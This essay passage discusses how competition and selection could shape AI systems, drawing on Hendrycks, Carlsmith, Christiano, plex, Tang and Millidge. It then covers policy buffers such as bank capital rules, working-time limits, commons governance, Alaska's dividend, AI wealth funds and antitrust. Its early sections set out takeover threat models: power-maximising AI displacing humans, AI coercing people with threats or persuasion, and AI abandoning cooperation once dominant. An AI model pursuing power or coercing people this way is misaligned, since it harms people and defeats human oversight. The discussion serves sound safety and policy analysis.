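Suppose engineers learn to build AI systems that do what their owners want, and many such systems then compete for centuries. Because software can copy itself, these systems could grow much faster than any human fortune has. In the model of savers and spenders, such high returns would let the savers overtake the spenders sooner. An AI system that pays for concerts, or for the comfort of the people it serves, is a spender, and systems that spend only on growth might eventually displace it.

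### Selection without malice

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made an early version of this argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He takes three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes, and AI systems are likely to meet all three because companies adapt them to different jobs, build new versions from old ones, and copy whatever does well.

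Hendrycks relies on the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait z changes in one round of copying:

change in average z = (Cov(w, z) + E[w·d]) / W

Here w is the number of copies a system leaves, W is the average of w, d is how much a system's copies differ from it in the trait, and E is the average over all systems. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more copies.

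Suppose 10% of systems cut corners and leave an average of 1.1 copies each per round, while the rest leave one. If the copies are exact (d = 0), the share of corner-cutters rises to 10.9% after one round, about half after 23 rounds and 93% after 50. The number of rounds matters more than the number of years, and Hendrycks thinks AI systems could go through thousands of changes an hour. But developers can change d by correcting systems. If they found and corrected one corner-cutter in twelve each round, the share would stop rising.

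Hendrycks calls the traits that spread "selfish", referring to behaviour, not intention. If one AI system is easy to switch off and another is so built into a company's daily work that switching it off would be a nuisance, the second is more likely to still be running next year, even if neither wants to survive.

The paper's evidence that competition already makes AI less safe is mainly historical. People could inspect the rules of IBM's chess program Deep Blue, but developers moved on to deep learning, which performs better and is much harder to understand. This shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that their systems have become more selfish. Another of the paper's examples, web browsers, is almost encouraging, because users did the selecting and chose what they wanted. Browser makers added pop-up blockers and fixed security holes, and Internet Explorer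 lost its users despite Microsoft's monopoly.

People could keep selecting AI systems in the same way as long as they can tell a useful system from one that only seems useful. Hendrycks doubts that people can tell the difference once the systems know more than they do. In El and Zou's experiment, training models to win over an audience usually made them less truthful, which gives his doubt some support.

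### The hardest version of the problem

In a 2025 talk called "Can Goodness Compete?", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separated several problems that people often treat as one. He thinks human workers will be unable to compete with AI in the long run, but that human values could still survive. AI systems could do all the work for human ends, just as a hired guard protects children on their parents' behalf. A second problem is that it may be harder to get an AI system to pursue something good than something easy to measure, such as clicks. Carlsmith asks what problems would remain if engineers solved that too.

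Competition could still leave everyone worse off, as in an arms race, or a race to settle space in which each side uses up resources it would rather have kept. Every side would welcome a way out, so Carlsmith is fairly hopeful that they could agree to stop, especially with better technology for making and enforcing promises.

Carlsmith is less hopeful about rivals whose values give them an advantage. His extreme case is "locusts", agents that want only to grow and to consume resources as fast as possible. They would gain nothing from an agreement to stop an arms race, because they like building weapons. Carlsmith later regretted the name because it makes these beings sound like pests, and suggested "power maximizer" instead.

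### Saving first and spending later

The standard reply is that an actor with other values can behave exactly like a power maximiser while the competition lasts, then spend what it has won on something else. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) names this idea after an argument in the mathematics of games. Suppose the second player in noughts and crosses had a sure way to win. The first player could put a mark anywhere and then use the same method, since an extra mark never hurts. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such method.

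Christiano imagines an AI system with alien aims that controls 1% of the world's resources, while humans control the rest. The humans could divide into 99 groups that each control 1% and copy the AI system's strategy. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much as the AI system does, so humans would keep about 99%, even if they didn't yet know what they wanted to do with it.

Under this plan, actors preserve their other values by postponing them. An actor that copies a pure saver has no slack until the race ends, and people alive in the meantime may not want to wait. Christiano considers a case where the AI system devotes all its resources to the distant future and humans devote only a tenth of theirs. The AI system then ends up with about 9% of the influence instead of 1%. He calls this a one-time advantage, which is right if humans set aside a fixed part of their wealth once and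 invest all of it. If they instead keep spending nine tenths of their income every year and the return is 100%, the AI system catches up in about five years.

### When copying fails

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, and thinks the most important is that people can't build AI systems that share their aims. Several others arise because people are fragile. An AI system that cares only about making paperclips can threaten to release a plague, and humans can't make the same threat in return. It also doesn't need to kill anyone if it can change people's minds, because an AI system that serves a person will pursue whatever that person is persuaded to want. A group with 1% of the resources might also threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half. Those who hold the other 99% can't copy that strategy, because they want the world to survive.

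Carlsmith adds that scruples can be a handicap. A good actor may refuse to lie or steal, and the most competitive way to organise an economy may involve suffering that a good actor won't accept. He grants that liberal societies have competed well for about a century, but thinks that is a small sample of the ways a society could work.

The researcher Wei Dai pointed out in the comments on Christiano's post that an AI system that respects its owner's wishes will follow them even when they are mistaken, so it may lose to a system that has no owner to obey.

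Waiting also works only if an actor's successors still want what it wanted. If each new generation of an AI system had a 99% chance of keeping the original aim, the aim would have a 37% chance of surviving 100 generations and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. An actor can reduce this risk by testing every successor, but the tests take time and resources. A rival that wants its descendants to hold power, whatever their aims, can skip the tests. But software can be copied exactly and checked against the original, so AI systems may preserve their aims far more easily than families or religions do.

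Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is close enough to use for planning. He notes that a majority can stop a minority instead of matching everything it does, or tax savers to recover some of what the majority has lost. Doing so requires the majority to notice in time and act together, as it must to escape an ordinary arms race.

### Why attack and defence matter

Whether locusts would take everything depends partly on how easily others can hold on to what they have. Carlsmith imagines locusts burning most of a galaxy's resources to reach the next galaxy slightly sooner. If a more careful fleet sets out a year before the locusts but travels 1% more slowly, the locusts overtake it 100 years after it sets out. The careful fleet is first to everything it can reach in that time, and the locusts get to the rest before it.

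If defence is easier than attack, the careful fleet can keep its region indefinitely. If attack is easier, the locusts can turn back and take the region, or force the fleet to spend so much on weapons that it has little left for anything else. The speed of light also limits how much the locusts gain by burning more. If the careful fleet travels at 99.9% of that speed, no rival can overtake it for about 1,000 years. But the Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so the locusts would still reach most of it first.

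One commenter on the talk thought there was about an 80% chance that defence would be easier in space, and so expected unrestrained locusts to destroy about 20% of the future's value. The commenter reasoned that distances are huge and attacking takes a lot of resources, so whoever arrives first can defend a place with a small part of its resources. Others replied that the most efficient structures might be too big to dodge an attack, or that someone might find a way to set off a chain reaction that destroys whole regions. All of this is guesswork about technology that nobody has built, and Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are.

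Carlsmith also admits that he made the problem harder by choosing the worst possible rival. Real competition might never produce a pure locust, but he thinks there is some pressure in that direction, because an actor that starts to value growth for its own sake may gain an edge over one that sees it as a means. He is also unsure that a world of locusts would be worthless. They would have to be highly intelligent to build spaceships and fight each other, and they might be conscious if consciousness comes with any sufficiently reflective mind. He still thinks the best futures would need limits on competition from such agents, although those limits could bring tyranny or stagnation.

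### Pythia and the local guardians

The writer plex, who has worked on AI safety for about a decade, thinks the pull toward pure power-seeking is much stronger. In an essay that draws on the philosopher Nick Land, plex calls the end point Pythia, an extremely intelligent system whose only goal is to increase its own power. The essay argues that capable agents of all kinds will seek power because it helps with almost any aim. Agents that put everything into gaining power grow faster than those that also pursue other goals, so they eventually control the future and every other value is lost. In plex's view, this process continues even after one system wins, because parts of that system can still compete for influence inside it.

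The argument does not justify the step from agents that use power to agents that want nothing else. A system that seeks power in order to build hospitals may be just as good at getting it during the race as one that wants only power. Selection can remove its interest in hospitals only if that interest slows it down, which could happen where strategy stealing fails. Plex does not think Pythia is inevitable, since a powerful system might guard against drift by checking itself and restoring an earlier, uncorrupted version. But plex expects any flaw in the system's original aims to grow, and therefore wants a complete theory of alignment before anyone builds such a system.

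Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, defended a more gradual approach in a conversation with plex. Tang would begin by making today's recommendation algorithms serve the people who use them. Communities could then use those systems to coordinate better and eventually build local AI guardians that Tang calls *kami*, after the spirits of Japanese shrines. Each would look after one community and have no goals beyond it.

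Plex doubted that such a guardian would stay limited, because a capable system has reasons to make itself more capable and companies would earn more from systems with fewer limits. Communities that kept people involved in every decision would lose to ones that didn't. A rule might not help much either. If every AI-run ship had to carry 100,000 humans, competition would push ships to carry them as cheaply as possible.

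Tang's counterexample was Freon, a refrigerant that damages the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments set deadlines for phasing out such chemicals before the replacements were ready for large-scale use, which pushed companies to develop them. Plex answered that replacing Freon was fairly cheap and that nobody has ever held back a technology as valuable as advanced AI.

The example is good evidence that an agreement can come before the technology that makes it affordable. It is weaker evidence about AI because banned gases are easy to detect. In 2018, scientists noticed from air samples that someone was making one of them again, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. Plex thinks it is much easier to hide how ambitious an AI system has become than to find out.

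Plex and Tang agreed on more than they expected to. Both think local guardians would need some shared means of stopping rule-breakers, so even the case for many small, limited systems seems to require something larger above them. Both would also count it as success if humanity found that the next step was unsafe and didn't take it. Plex still saw Tang's plan mainly as a way to gain time for solving alignment.

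### Competition as the source of values

Beren Millidge argued nearly the opposite in a December 2025 keynote. Plankton live in nearly uniform water and compete fiercely for light, yet no super-plankton has replaced the others. Energy an organism puts into one ability can't go to another, so specialists survive. Each species also creates openings for new ones. When one species becomes very common, others do well by specialising against it, much as weaker players band together against whoever is about to win.

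Competition can preserve variety, as it does among plankton, but Millidge recognises that this doesn't mean it preserves anything people care about, so the main argument concerns humans. Our ancestors also lived under harsh competition, and they evolved to love their friends. Millidge's explanation is that groups who cooperate beat individuals who don't. Affection holds a group together, while anger and envy make people punish cheats and resist anyone who becomes too powerful. Curiosity and play help them discover things. Cultures then turned these drives into principles such as duty, justice and, later, liberalism, which lets people who disagree work together. Millidge argues that liberal societies outcompeted most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

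In this account, slack doesn't favor human values, because an actor that is free to depart from the best strategy will mostly drift at random, and most such changes are bad. The actor loses fitness and may end up with habits that even it doesn't value.

Drift also makes slack useful in Slate Star Codex's story of the alien eye, where animals with one useless part of an eye survive by luck until a descendant has all three parts. So Millidge's objection applies best to slack that is never tested. Competition has a mixed record too. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* attributes xenophobia, which also helped groups stick together, to the same evolutionary process.

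### Would AI systems meet the conditions?

Millidge doesn't claim that competition always leads to kindness. It does so under certain conditions, which AI systems might or might not meet.

| Condition | Why it helps | How AI systems might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | A coalition can restrain any one member | One system might outgrow all the others combined |
| Gains from working together | Trade pays better than fighting | A system with a single fixed aim may have little to trade |
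| Cheating is possible, but others can stop it | People develop norms such as honesty to deal with it | Systems that can read each other's workings may not need such norms |
| Repeated dealings, memory and reputation | A cheat loses future partners | Long lives and better records would strengthen this |
| Good communication | Partners can agree on terms | Systems could share their internal states directly |
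| Limited ability to calculate | It is easier to follow a rule such as "don't steal" than to work out every case | A fast enough system could calculate exactly when betrayal pays |

Equal power may matter most for whether cooperation survives. Suppose two systems each gain 3 from every round in which they cooperate. One that betrays its partner gets 5 that round and 1 in each later round, because the partner stops trusting it. If there is always a 90% chance of another round, they can expect ten rounds. Cooperation is then worth 30 and betrayal 14, so even a selfish system cooperates. But if one system becomes strong enough to seize everything the other owns, and that is worth 40, it gains more by seizing than by cooperating, so concern for its reputation no longer protects the weaker system.

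Some features that make cooperation easy for AI systems also threaten this balance. Millidge argues that no ancient empire took over the world because a pharaoh had to send generals who might rebel and officials who might keep the taxes. An AI system could send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it, and systems could also merge. Groups could therefore grow far larger than any empire, and perhaps combine into one enormous mind with no equals to restrain it. Millidge thinks such a mind might still have decent values, since it would have had to offer its members something they could all accept. That seems plausible for members who could have refused to join, but less so for anyone too weak to influence the terms.

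Several people who replied to the talk accepted that AI systems might cooperate but doubted that this would preserve what people value. One distinguished between caring about a friend for the friend's own sake and acting like a friend because it is useful. A child who relies on her parents for lifts stops asking soon after she learns to drive. A clever AI system could likewise stop cooperating as soon as cooperation was no longer useful to it. It might not need partners, because with more chips it could run more copies of itself.

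Another commenter compared a future of cooperating machines to a world containing only corporations. Corporations keep agreements and guard their reputations, but few people would see value in a world where they had no humans left to serve. Someone else noted that people cooperate well with each other but have treated other animals badly.

The broadest reply agreed with Millidge that slack doesn't reliably produce good outcomes, but argued that no natural force does, including competition. Millidge mostly agreed, and restated the original claim more modestly, saying that competition can produce goodness and did so in human evolution. Cooperation may be common among advanced minds, but it need not include humans or lead to values that humans would recognise as good.

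Millidge advises making as many AI systems as possible share at least some human values, even if they differ on the rest, so that they have a reason to band together against a system that shares none. This would protect people only if enough of the systems cared about people for their own sake from the start, because people may eventually have little to offer in trade.

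## Rules that make everyone keep a buffer

Shared values might stop rivals from spending everything on winning, but people have much more experience with shared rules. If a rule makes every rival keep the same amount of slack, nobody falls behind by keeping it.

Such a rule can benefit both rivals in the contest for a prize of 100. Without a limit, each spends 25 and can expect a net gain of 25. If a rule limits each to spending 10, each still wins half the time and can expect a net gain of 40. The limit works only because both would otherwise spend more than 10, so a limit of 30 would change nothing.

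The table shows what one side can expect to keep. If one side holds its spending to 10, a rival with no limit does best by spending about 22.

| | Rival keeps to 10 | Rival spends freely |
|---|---|---|
| This side keeps to 10 | 40 | 21.6 |
| This side spends freely | 46.8 | 25 |

Each side does better by spending freely, whatever the other does, so somebody has to enforce the limit. If only one side restrains itself, it ends up slightly worse off than in the open contest, and its rival gains nearly 22.

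The limit's effect on everyone else depends on what the rivals were spending on. The public loses nothing if they lobby less. But if they were competing by cutting prices, their customers pay for the slack through higher prices, as buyers of Chinese polysilicon did.

### Capital that banks must hold

Competition can make banks less cautious, and a bank that holds extra capital on its own usually earns less on each dollar its owners put in. After the 2007–09 financial crisis, the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors from the main economies, agreed on common requirements called Basel III. These set the capital banks must hold as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe one.

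Banks must hold at least 4.5% in the best kind of capital, mainly shares and retained profits. They must also hold a conservation buffer of 2.5%, which they may use up in bad times. National authorities can add a countercyclical buffer, normally up to 2.5%, when lending grows dangerously fast, and remove it in a downturn. The largest banks must hold more.

Suppose a bank has $100 billion of risk-weighted assets and no countercyclical buffer applies. It needs $7 billion of capital to meet both requirements. If losses reduce its capital to $6 billion, it can go on lending, but it must keep at least 60% of its earnings instead of paying them out as dividends and bonuses. At $5 billion, it must keep everything it earns. By contrast, according to the Basel Committee's *Buffer usability and cyclicality in the Basel framework* (2022), banks in the crisis cut lending but kept up their dividends,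 and the British bank Lloyds TSB paid its shareholders 167% of what it lost.

Banks therefore entered the COVID-19 pandemic with more capital, and the Basel Committee (2021) concluded that they would have come under greater stress without the reforms. That is plausible, but the pandemic was an incomplete test because extensive government support kept many borrowers from defaulting.

Supervisors also urged banks to use their buffers to keep lending. Most banks stayed well above the required levels, but those with little to spare seem to have limited their lending. Berróspide and colleagues, whose work the Basel Committee reviews, found that American banks with below-median room above their requirements reduced lending to small and medium-sized firms by 1.4 percentage points relative to other banks, and were 4.6 points more likely to end a lending relationship. In the euro area, Couaillier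 and colleagues found a gap of about 3.5 points between the quarter of banks with the least room and the rest. Duncan and colleagues found no such effect in a broad set of American banks, and in the committee's own data the link was no longer statistically significant once the committee controlled for differences between banks. Overall, the evidence suggests that banks with little room were reluctant to use their buffers, but it is not conclusive.

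A bank may be reluctant to use its buffer because doing so can mean cutting the dividend, which tends to lower the share price, and because it can't be sure how its supervisor will react. The economist Charles Goodhart compared such a buffer to the last taxi at a railway station late at night, whose driver refuses to take a weary traveller because a local rule says that one taxi must always be waiting there. If banks treat the buffer as part of the minimum requirement, it still protects depositors when a bank fails, but it does little to keep banks lending.

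A bank looks weak if it is the only one using its buffer, but none stands out if the authorities lower the requirement for every bank. Most authorities with a countercyclical buffer released it in 2020. The committee found that reductions in capital requirements generally helped banks keep lending, although the evidence for this buffer was weaker, perhaps because few countries had built one up. Several countries have since decided to maintain one even in normal times, so that they have something to release.

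### Limits on working hours

Employees who compete for promotion can also use up their slack by staying late, since managers can see long hours more easily than good work. The European Union's Working Time Directive limits this competition. According to the European Commission, it caps work at an average of 48 hours a week, including overtime, and guarantees daily and weekly rest. Countries normally calculate the average over up to four months, so a 60-hour week is legal if later weeks are shorter.

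According to Eurostat, roughly 4% of employees in the EU usually work 49 hours or more a week, compared with nearly 30% of the self-employed, whom the directive mostly does not cover. The directive probably explains only part of this gap, because shop owners, for example, have other reasons to stay late, and many employees would work 40 hours even without it.

Countries can let individual employees agree to work more than 48 hours a week. Eurofound's *Opting out of the European Working Time Directive* notes that there are few national figures on how many do. Signing is formally voluntary, but an employee who signs gains an edge over colleagues who don't, just as the side that spent freely did in the table. If all of them sign, they work longer hours and none has an edge. Individual opt-outs can therefore undo the limit for everyone, even if most employees would have voted to keep it.

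The limit is also harder to meet where an employer has no spare staff. In 2000 and 2003, the EU's court ruled that time doctors spend on call at a hospital counts as work. Hospitals then needed more doctors to cover the same nights, and several countries instead let health care workers opt out of the limit. *Commission analyses reveal gaps in working time protection*, from the public service union federation EPSU, reports that the Czech Republic and Latvia have stopped using the opt-out in health services. Four countries still allow it in general. EPSU also lists Ireland, Cyprus and Italy among the countries that exclude some police officers, soldiers or prison staff from the rules. The Commission considers such exclusions generally inconsistent with the directive.

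### Users who write their own rules

Sometimes the rivals can make and enforce the rule themselves. Until the 1980s, many scholars assumed that people who shared a forest or fishery would ruin it unless the government took it over or divided it into private property. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed such resources for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she proposed eight principles that the lasting arrangements had in common. The fish and trees these communities leave unharvested are a buffer for all their members.

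Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) checked these principles against 91 later studies in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*. They drew 77 cases from the more detailed studies and noted which principles each community followed and whether it had looked after its resource over the long term. They split three of the principles into two parts each. The totals in the table vary because many cases lacked information on some principles.

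| Principle | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
|---|---|---|
| It is clear who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| The resource has clear boundaries | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Limits on use suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Benefits are in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users can help change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Somebody monitors use and the resource | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
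| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Penalties rise with the offence | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| Government lets users make their own rules | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Local groups belong to larger ones | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Two forests in Nepal show why it matters who the guards answer to. At Jylachitti, the villagers hired two guards, paid them from household contributions and supervised their work. At Dhulikhel, the local authorities paid the guards, the villagers did not supervise them, and people were starting to take too much wood. Some communities need no guards. Farmers in one Peruvian irrigation system water one section of land at a time, so neighbours can see if anyone takes too much water.

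Some communities also have rules that guarantee everyone a minimum. In the Taos Valley of New Mexico, irrigation groups divide both water and maintenance work among members in proportion to the land each owns. In a drought, they change the rule so that everyone gets enough water to survive.

The counts show that some arrangements go with success, but not that they cause it. A community that gets along well may find it easier both to hold meetings and to protect its forest. A study of 95 Indian forests found that those with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villages hire guards when a forest is already degraded. The 31 studies that never mentioned Ostrom's principles supported them at least as strongly as the other 60 did, which suggests that researchers didn't find the principles only because they were looking for them.

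These arrangements often break down when outsiders or markets arrive. In the 1990s, people from outside the traditional fishing communities of Chilika Lake in India began to compete for the catch, and four community members were shot during violence in 1999. In Papua New Guinea, villages close to a market had probably overfished their most valuable species. Some critics also point to capture from within, when a village assembly formally exists but a few powerful people make its decisions. Cox and colleagues did not test whether the principles work for groups much larger than a community.

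### A yearly payment in Alaska

Most of these rules stop rivals from giving up their slack to compete. A regular payment to everyone gives people some slack however well they compete. Alaska has made such a payment since 1982.

When Alaska first received a large oil windfall, its legislators quickly spent nearly $900 million. Voters then set up the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil royalties, partly to keep the money out of politicians' reach. The fund pays out part of its returns as an equal dividend to nearly every resident, including children. The dividend was $331 in 1984 and $2,072 in 2015.

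Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, examined whether Alaska's cash payments made people stop working. Since almost everyone in Alaska gets the money, they compared the state with a weighted mix of other states that had closely resembled it before the payments began. They found no effect on the share of people with jobs, but the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%.

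Research on lottery winners suggests that the dividend alone should have reduced the employment rate by about 1.7 percentage points. But Alaskans spend much of the money locally, which creates jobs, and earlier research suggests that this should have added about 1.0 point. The main estimate was a rise of 0.1 points. People seemed to work less in industries that sell mostly outside the state, while work in industries that serve local customers hardly changed. This fits the explanation that local spending offset the fall in work, though Jones and Marinescu call the evidence only suggestive. They also can't tell whether the additional part-time workers had cut their hours or had newly joined the labour force.

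Some people who cut their hours presumably used their slack as they wished, so the increase in part-time work isn't necessarily bad. In a 2017 survey, 40% of Alaskans said the dividend had made quite a bit or a great deal of difference to their lives, and 20% said it had made none. A $2,000 payment can replace a broken boiler but can't support someone who leaves a bad job, so we can learn little from Alaska about how people would respond to a payment large enough to live on.

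### Shares in an economy run by AI

If AI replaced most wages, people would need much larger payments than Alaska's. In June 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would put half the stock of the largest AI companies into a public fund. His Senate office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5% of the fund each year would give every American more than $1,000. Paying each person $20,000 a year would require a fund about 20 times as large.

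According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the one-time tax would apply to AI companies with annual sales above $200 million. The fund could not sell its shares, so the payments would have to come from company dividends, and Sanders acknowledges that many of these companies make no profit. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares and could try to block decisions that threatened jobs. Roll Call considers the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress.

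Other proposals would give the public a smaller share. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested a 5% stake in each leading company, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*. At the valuations behind Sanders's figure, that stake would provide about $100 a person with the same 5% payout. OpenAI has also proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in both AI companies and firms that use AI, though it calls its ideas "early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

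Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* points out that OpenAI does not specify where the fund's money would come from. Altman has elsewhere suggested taxing large companies at 2.5% of their value. If the companies paid this tax every year in new shares and the fund kept them all, the public would own about half of each company after 27 years.

The British member of parliament Liam Byrne has called for a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026). When TIME asked President Trump about the US taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

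The Windfall Trust, a nonprofit that studies how to share the gains from AI, sees several problems with public stakes in AI companies. In *How Trump and Sanders would take AI stocks*, it warns that a government that relies partly on these companies' profits has a reason to protect them, perhaps by going easy on regulation or keeping new competitors out. If the profits go to chip makers or to businesses that use AI, a fund holding only AI developers would miss them. A fund for Americans also does nothing for people elsewhere who lose their jobs to the same systems. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may want the government as a shareholder for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit.

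GovAI's *The Windfall Clause* proposes that AI firms commit in advance to donate a large part of any extremely large profits. The clause would not change who owns the firms. The Future of Life Institute gives the example of a company whose profits reach 1% of world output, or more than $1 trillion a year. It also describes a newer version, in which the money would go into a fund that belongs to everyone on Earth.

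A promise to share a windfall is cheap to make early. A company that sees a 1% chance of a $1 trillion windfall and pledges a fifth of it gives up $2 billion on average. Once it has the trillion, keeping the promise costs $200 billion, and it can afford excellent lawyers to contest the pledge. Investors may also prefer a rival that has promised nothing. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development before having to pause, and a windfall clause would be much more expensive to honour.

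The Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* describes a plan from Anthropic that would match support to the damage. Insurance against lower wages and savings accounts invested in capital would start now, and unemployment benefits would grow if joblessness reached the level of a recession. Regular payments like a basic income, along with new taxes, would come only with unprecedented unemployment. This avoids paying for a disaster that may not happen. But people would have to win the largest payments after losing their jobs, when they could no longer strike for them. If the savings accounts start now, people would at least own something by then.

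### Where these rules give way

A rival not bound by the rule can take much of what the rule saves. Suppose a third side joins the contest for 100 and is exempt from the limit of 10. It does best by spending about 25 and can expect to keep 31, while the other two keep 12 each. With no rule, each of the three would have kept 11, so the two that obey it still gain a little, but the outsider gains far more.

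When buyers compare only prices, a producer that doesn't have to keep a buffer could take all the sales, so requiring American mask factories to keep spare machines might only send more orders to China. Requiring every hospital to stock masks or pay toward domestic capacity would be safer, because few patients will go abroad to avoid the extra cost. The same reasoning favours taxing AI where customers use it, since a developer can move its headquarters more easily than its customers can move.

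Firms can also follow a rule while defeating its purpose. Before the euro crisis, European rules let banks hold euro-zone government bonds with no capital against them, as if those governments could not default. In 2012, private holders of Greek bonds lost more than half of the face value. Other lending moves outside the bank rules, and companies that are not banks now make most American home loans. Some EU countries apply the 48-hour limit to each job separately, so a person with two jobs can legally work far longer. AI developers can't see how much of a rival's computing power goes into safety as easily as farmers on a Peruvian hillside can see who is taking too much water.

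Buffers are most vulnerable when nobody has needed them for a while. From 1996 to 2006, most American banks paid nothing for deposit insurance, because the law stopped the regulator from charging sound banks once the insurance fund had reached its target. By the end of 2009, the fund was in deficit. Banks could have paid in during the good years, but the regulator had to charge them during a crisis, when they could least afford it.

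Whoever pays for an income floor can also lower it. In 2016, after oil prices fell, Alaska's governor, Bill Walker, vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and each resident received $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year. Alaskans could at least vote against Walker, and most had wages or other income, which people living entirely on an AI dividend would lack.

Giving people shares makes the floor harder for a government to withdraw, but owners can lose their shares in other ways. In the early 1990s, Russia gave every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people needed cash and sold their vouchers cheaply, and managers and a few investors gained control of much of the country's industry. A ban on selling would have kept the shares spread among more people, but they could not have sold them for cash in an emergency.

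## Limits on turning advantage into power

The people who run a public fund can take its money. Malaysia set up the state investment fund 1MDB in 2009, and the US Justice Department says officials and their associates stole more than $4.5 billion from it. Hundreds of millions of dollars went into the bank accounts of the prime minister, Najib Razak, who chaired the fund's advisory board. In 2015 Najib replaced the attorney general, whose office was investigating, and the replacement cleared him. But Najib couldn't dismiss the investigators in Switzerland, Singapore and the United States. Voters removed him in 2018, and a Malaysian court convicted him two years later.

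Any reserve gives people a reason to seize it, and those who guard it are usually best placed to do so. Rules that make everyone keep a buffer therefore need support from rules that limit what people can do with wealth or office.

### What money and office may not buy

In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the political philosopher Michael Walzer argues that inequality does the most damage when people can turn one advantage into all the others. A rich woman can own a yacht without making anyone else less of a citizen, as long as her money doesn't also buy her a verdict or a seat in parliament. Walzer calls the sales that a society forbids "blocked exchanges", and his list includes votes, public offices, criminal justice and exemptions from military service.

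During the American Civil War, a man drafted into the Union army could pay $300 to stay at home or hire a substitute. Draft riots in New York killed more than 100 people in July 1863. Congress ended the $300 payment for most men a year later, but those who could afford a substitute could still hire one.

Blocked exchanges let people keep what they win but are meant to stop them from using it to win the next contest. The experiment with imaginary chickens suggests this can work, because the players' shares were much more equal when Akerlof and colleagues stopped office-holders from buying votes.

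Limits on campaign money are the nearest equivalent in real elections. In 2010, the US Supreme Court's *Citizens United* ruling let corporations and unions spend unlimited amounts on elections if they didn't coordinate with candidates. About half the states had banned such spending, and *The Business of American Democracy* (Klumpp, Mialon and Williams, 2016) compared them with the rest. Republican candidates' chances of winning a seat in the state's lower house rose by about four percentage points where the ruling ended a ban, which suggests that the bans had affected who won.

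Brazil capped spending on mayoral campaigns in 2016, using a formula that gave some towns stricter caps than otherwise similar towns. *Money and Politics* (Avis, Ferraz, Finan and colleagues, 2022) found that stricter caps attracted more candidates, who were less wealthy on average. But health and education in those towns did not measurably improve in the short run. The study supports the idea that spending caps can change who gets power, but it doesn't show that the winners used it better.

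The separation of powers applies the same idea to public office. James Madison argued in 1788 that each branch of government needs both the means and a personal motive to resist the others. Najib blocked the investigation at home because one office gave him control over another. The separation can also fail when one party controls every branch and its members would rather protect their leader than their institution.

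### Antitrust and the number of rivals

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho argues that competition policy should return to its original purpose of limiting power. When Senator John Sherman argued for the first federal antitrust law in 1890, he called one man's control over a necessity of life "a kingly prerogative". Since the 1970s, regulators have mostly asked whether a merger would hurt consumers. Carvalho thinks that test is enough for a case like the 2020 merger of T-Mobile and Sprint, which might have raised phone bills but could hardly threaten democracy. But a company that supplied much of the world's mental work could not only overcharge but also cut off a firm it disliked or bring a whole country to a standstill.

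Regulators usually measure concentration by adding up the squares of firms' market shares. Four firms with 25% each score 2,500, and the score rises to 3,750 if two of them merge. But if an AI company buys a power company, the score doesn't change in either market. Carvalho therefore wants regulators to map who controls what across the whole economy.

In one example, an investor pays $51 billion for 51% of a company worth $100 billion. That company buys 51% of ten firms worth $10 billion each, and each of those buys 51% of ten firms worth $1 billion each. The investor now controls 111 companies worth a combined $300 billion, although his share of that value is only about $90 billion.

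Breaking up a company without considering who owns it can achieve little. When the US Supreme Court ordered the breakup of Standard Oil in 1911, John D. Rockefeller received shares in all the successor companies and became much richer as the shares rose in price.

Antitrust enforcement can spread a monopoly's technology. A 1956 settlement made the Bell telephone company license its existing patents for free. Watzinger, Fackler, Nagler and colleagues (2020) found in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* that this produced a lasting increase in other companies' inventions, but only outside telecommunications. Within telecommunications, Bell could still keep competitors out, so access to its patents helped them little. This is good evidence that sharing a technology helps newcomers only if they can also reach customers. In AI, they would presumably need chips and electricity too.

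However, competition policy adds rivals, which can increase the pressure to compete. In the contest for a prize of 100, two rivals spend a total of 50, while five spend a total of 80. Splitting one dominant AI developer into five would make each less able to dominate, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model suggests that all five would put less into safety. Polborn's earlier model suggests the opposite, so the effect on safety is uncertain.

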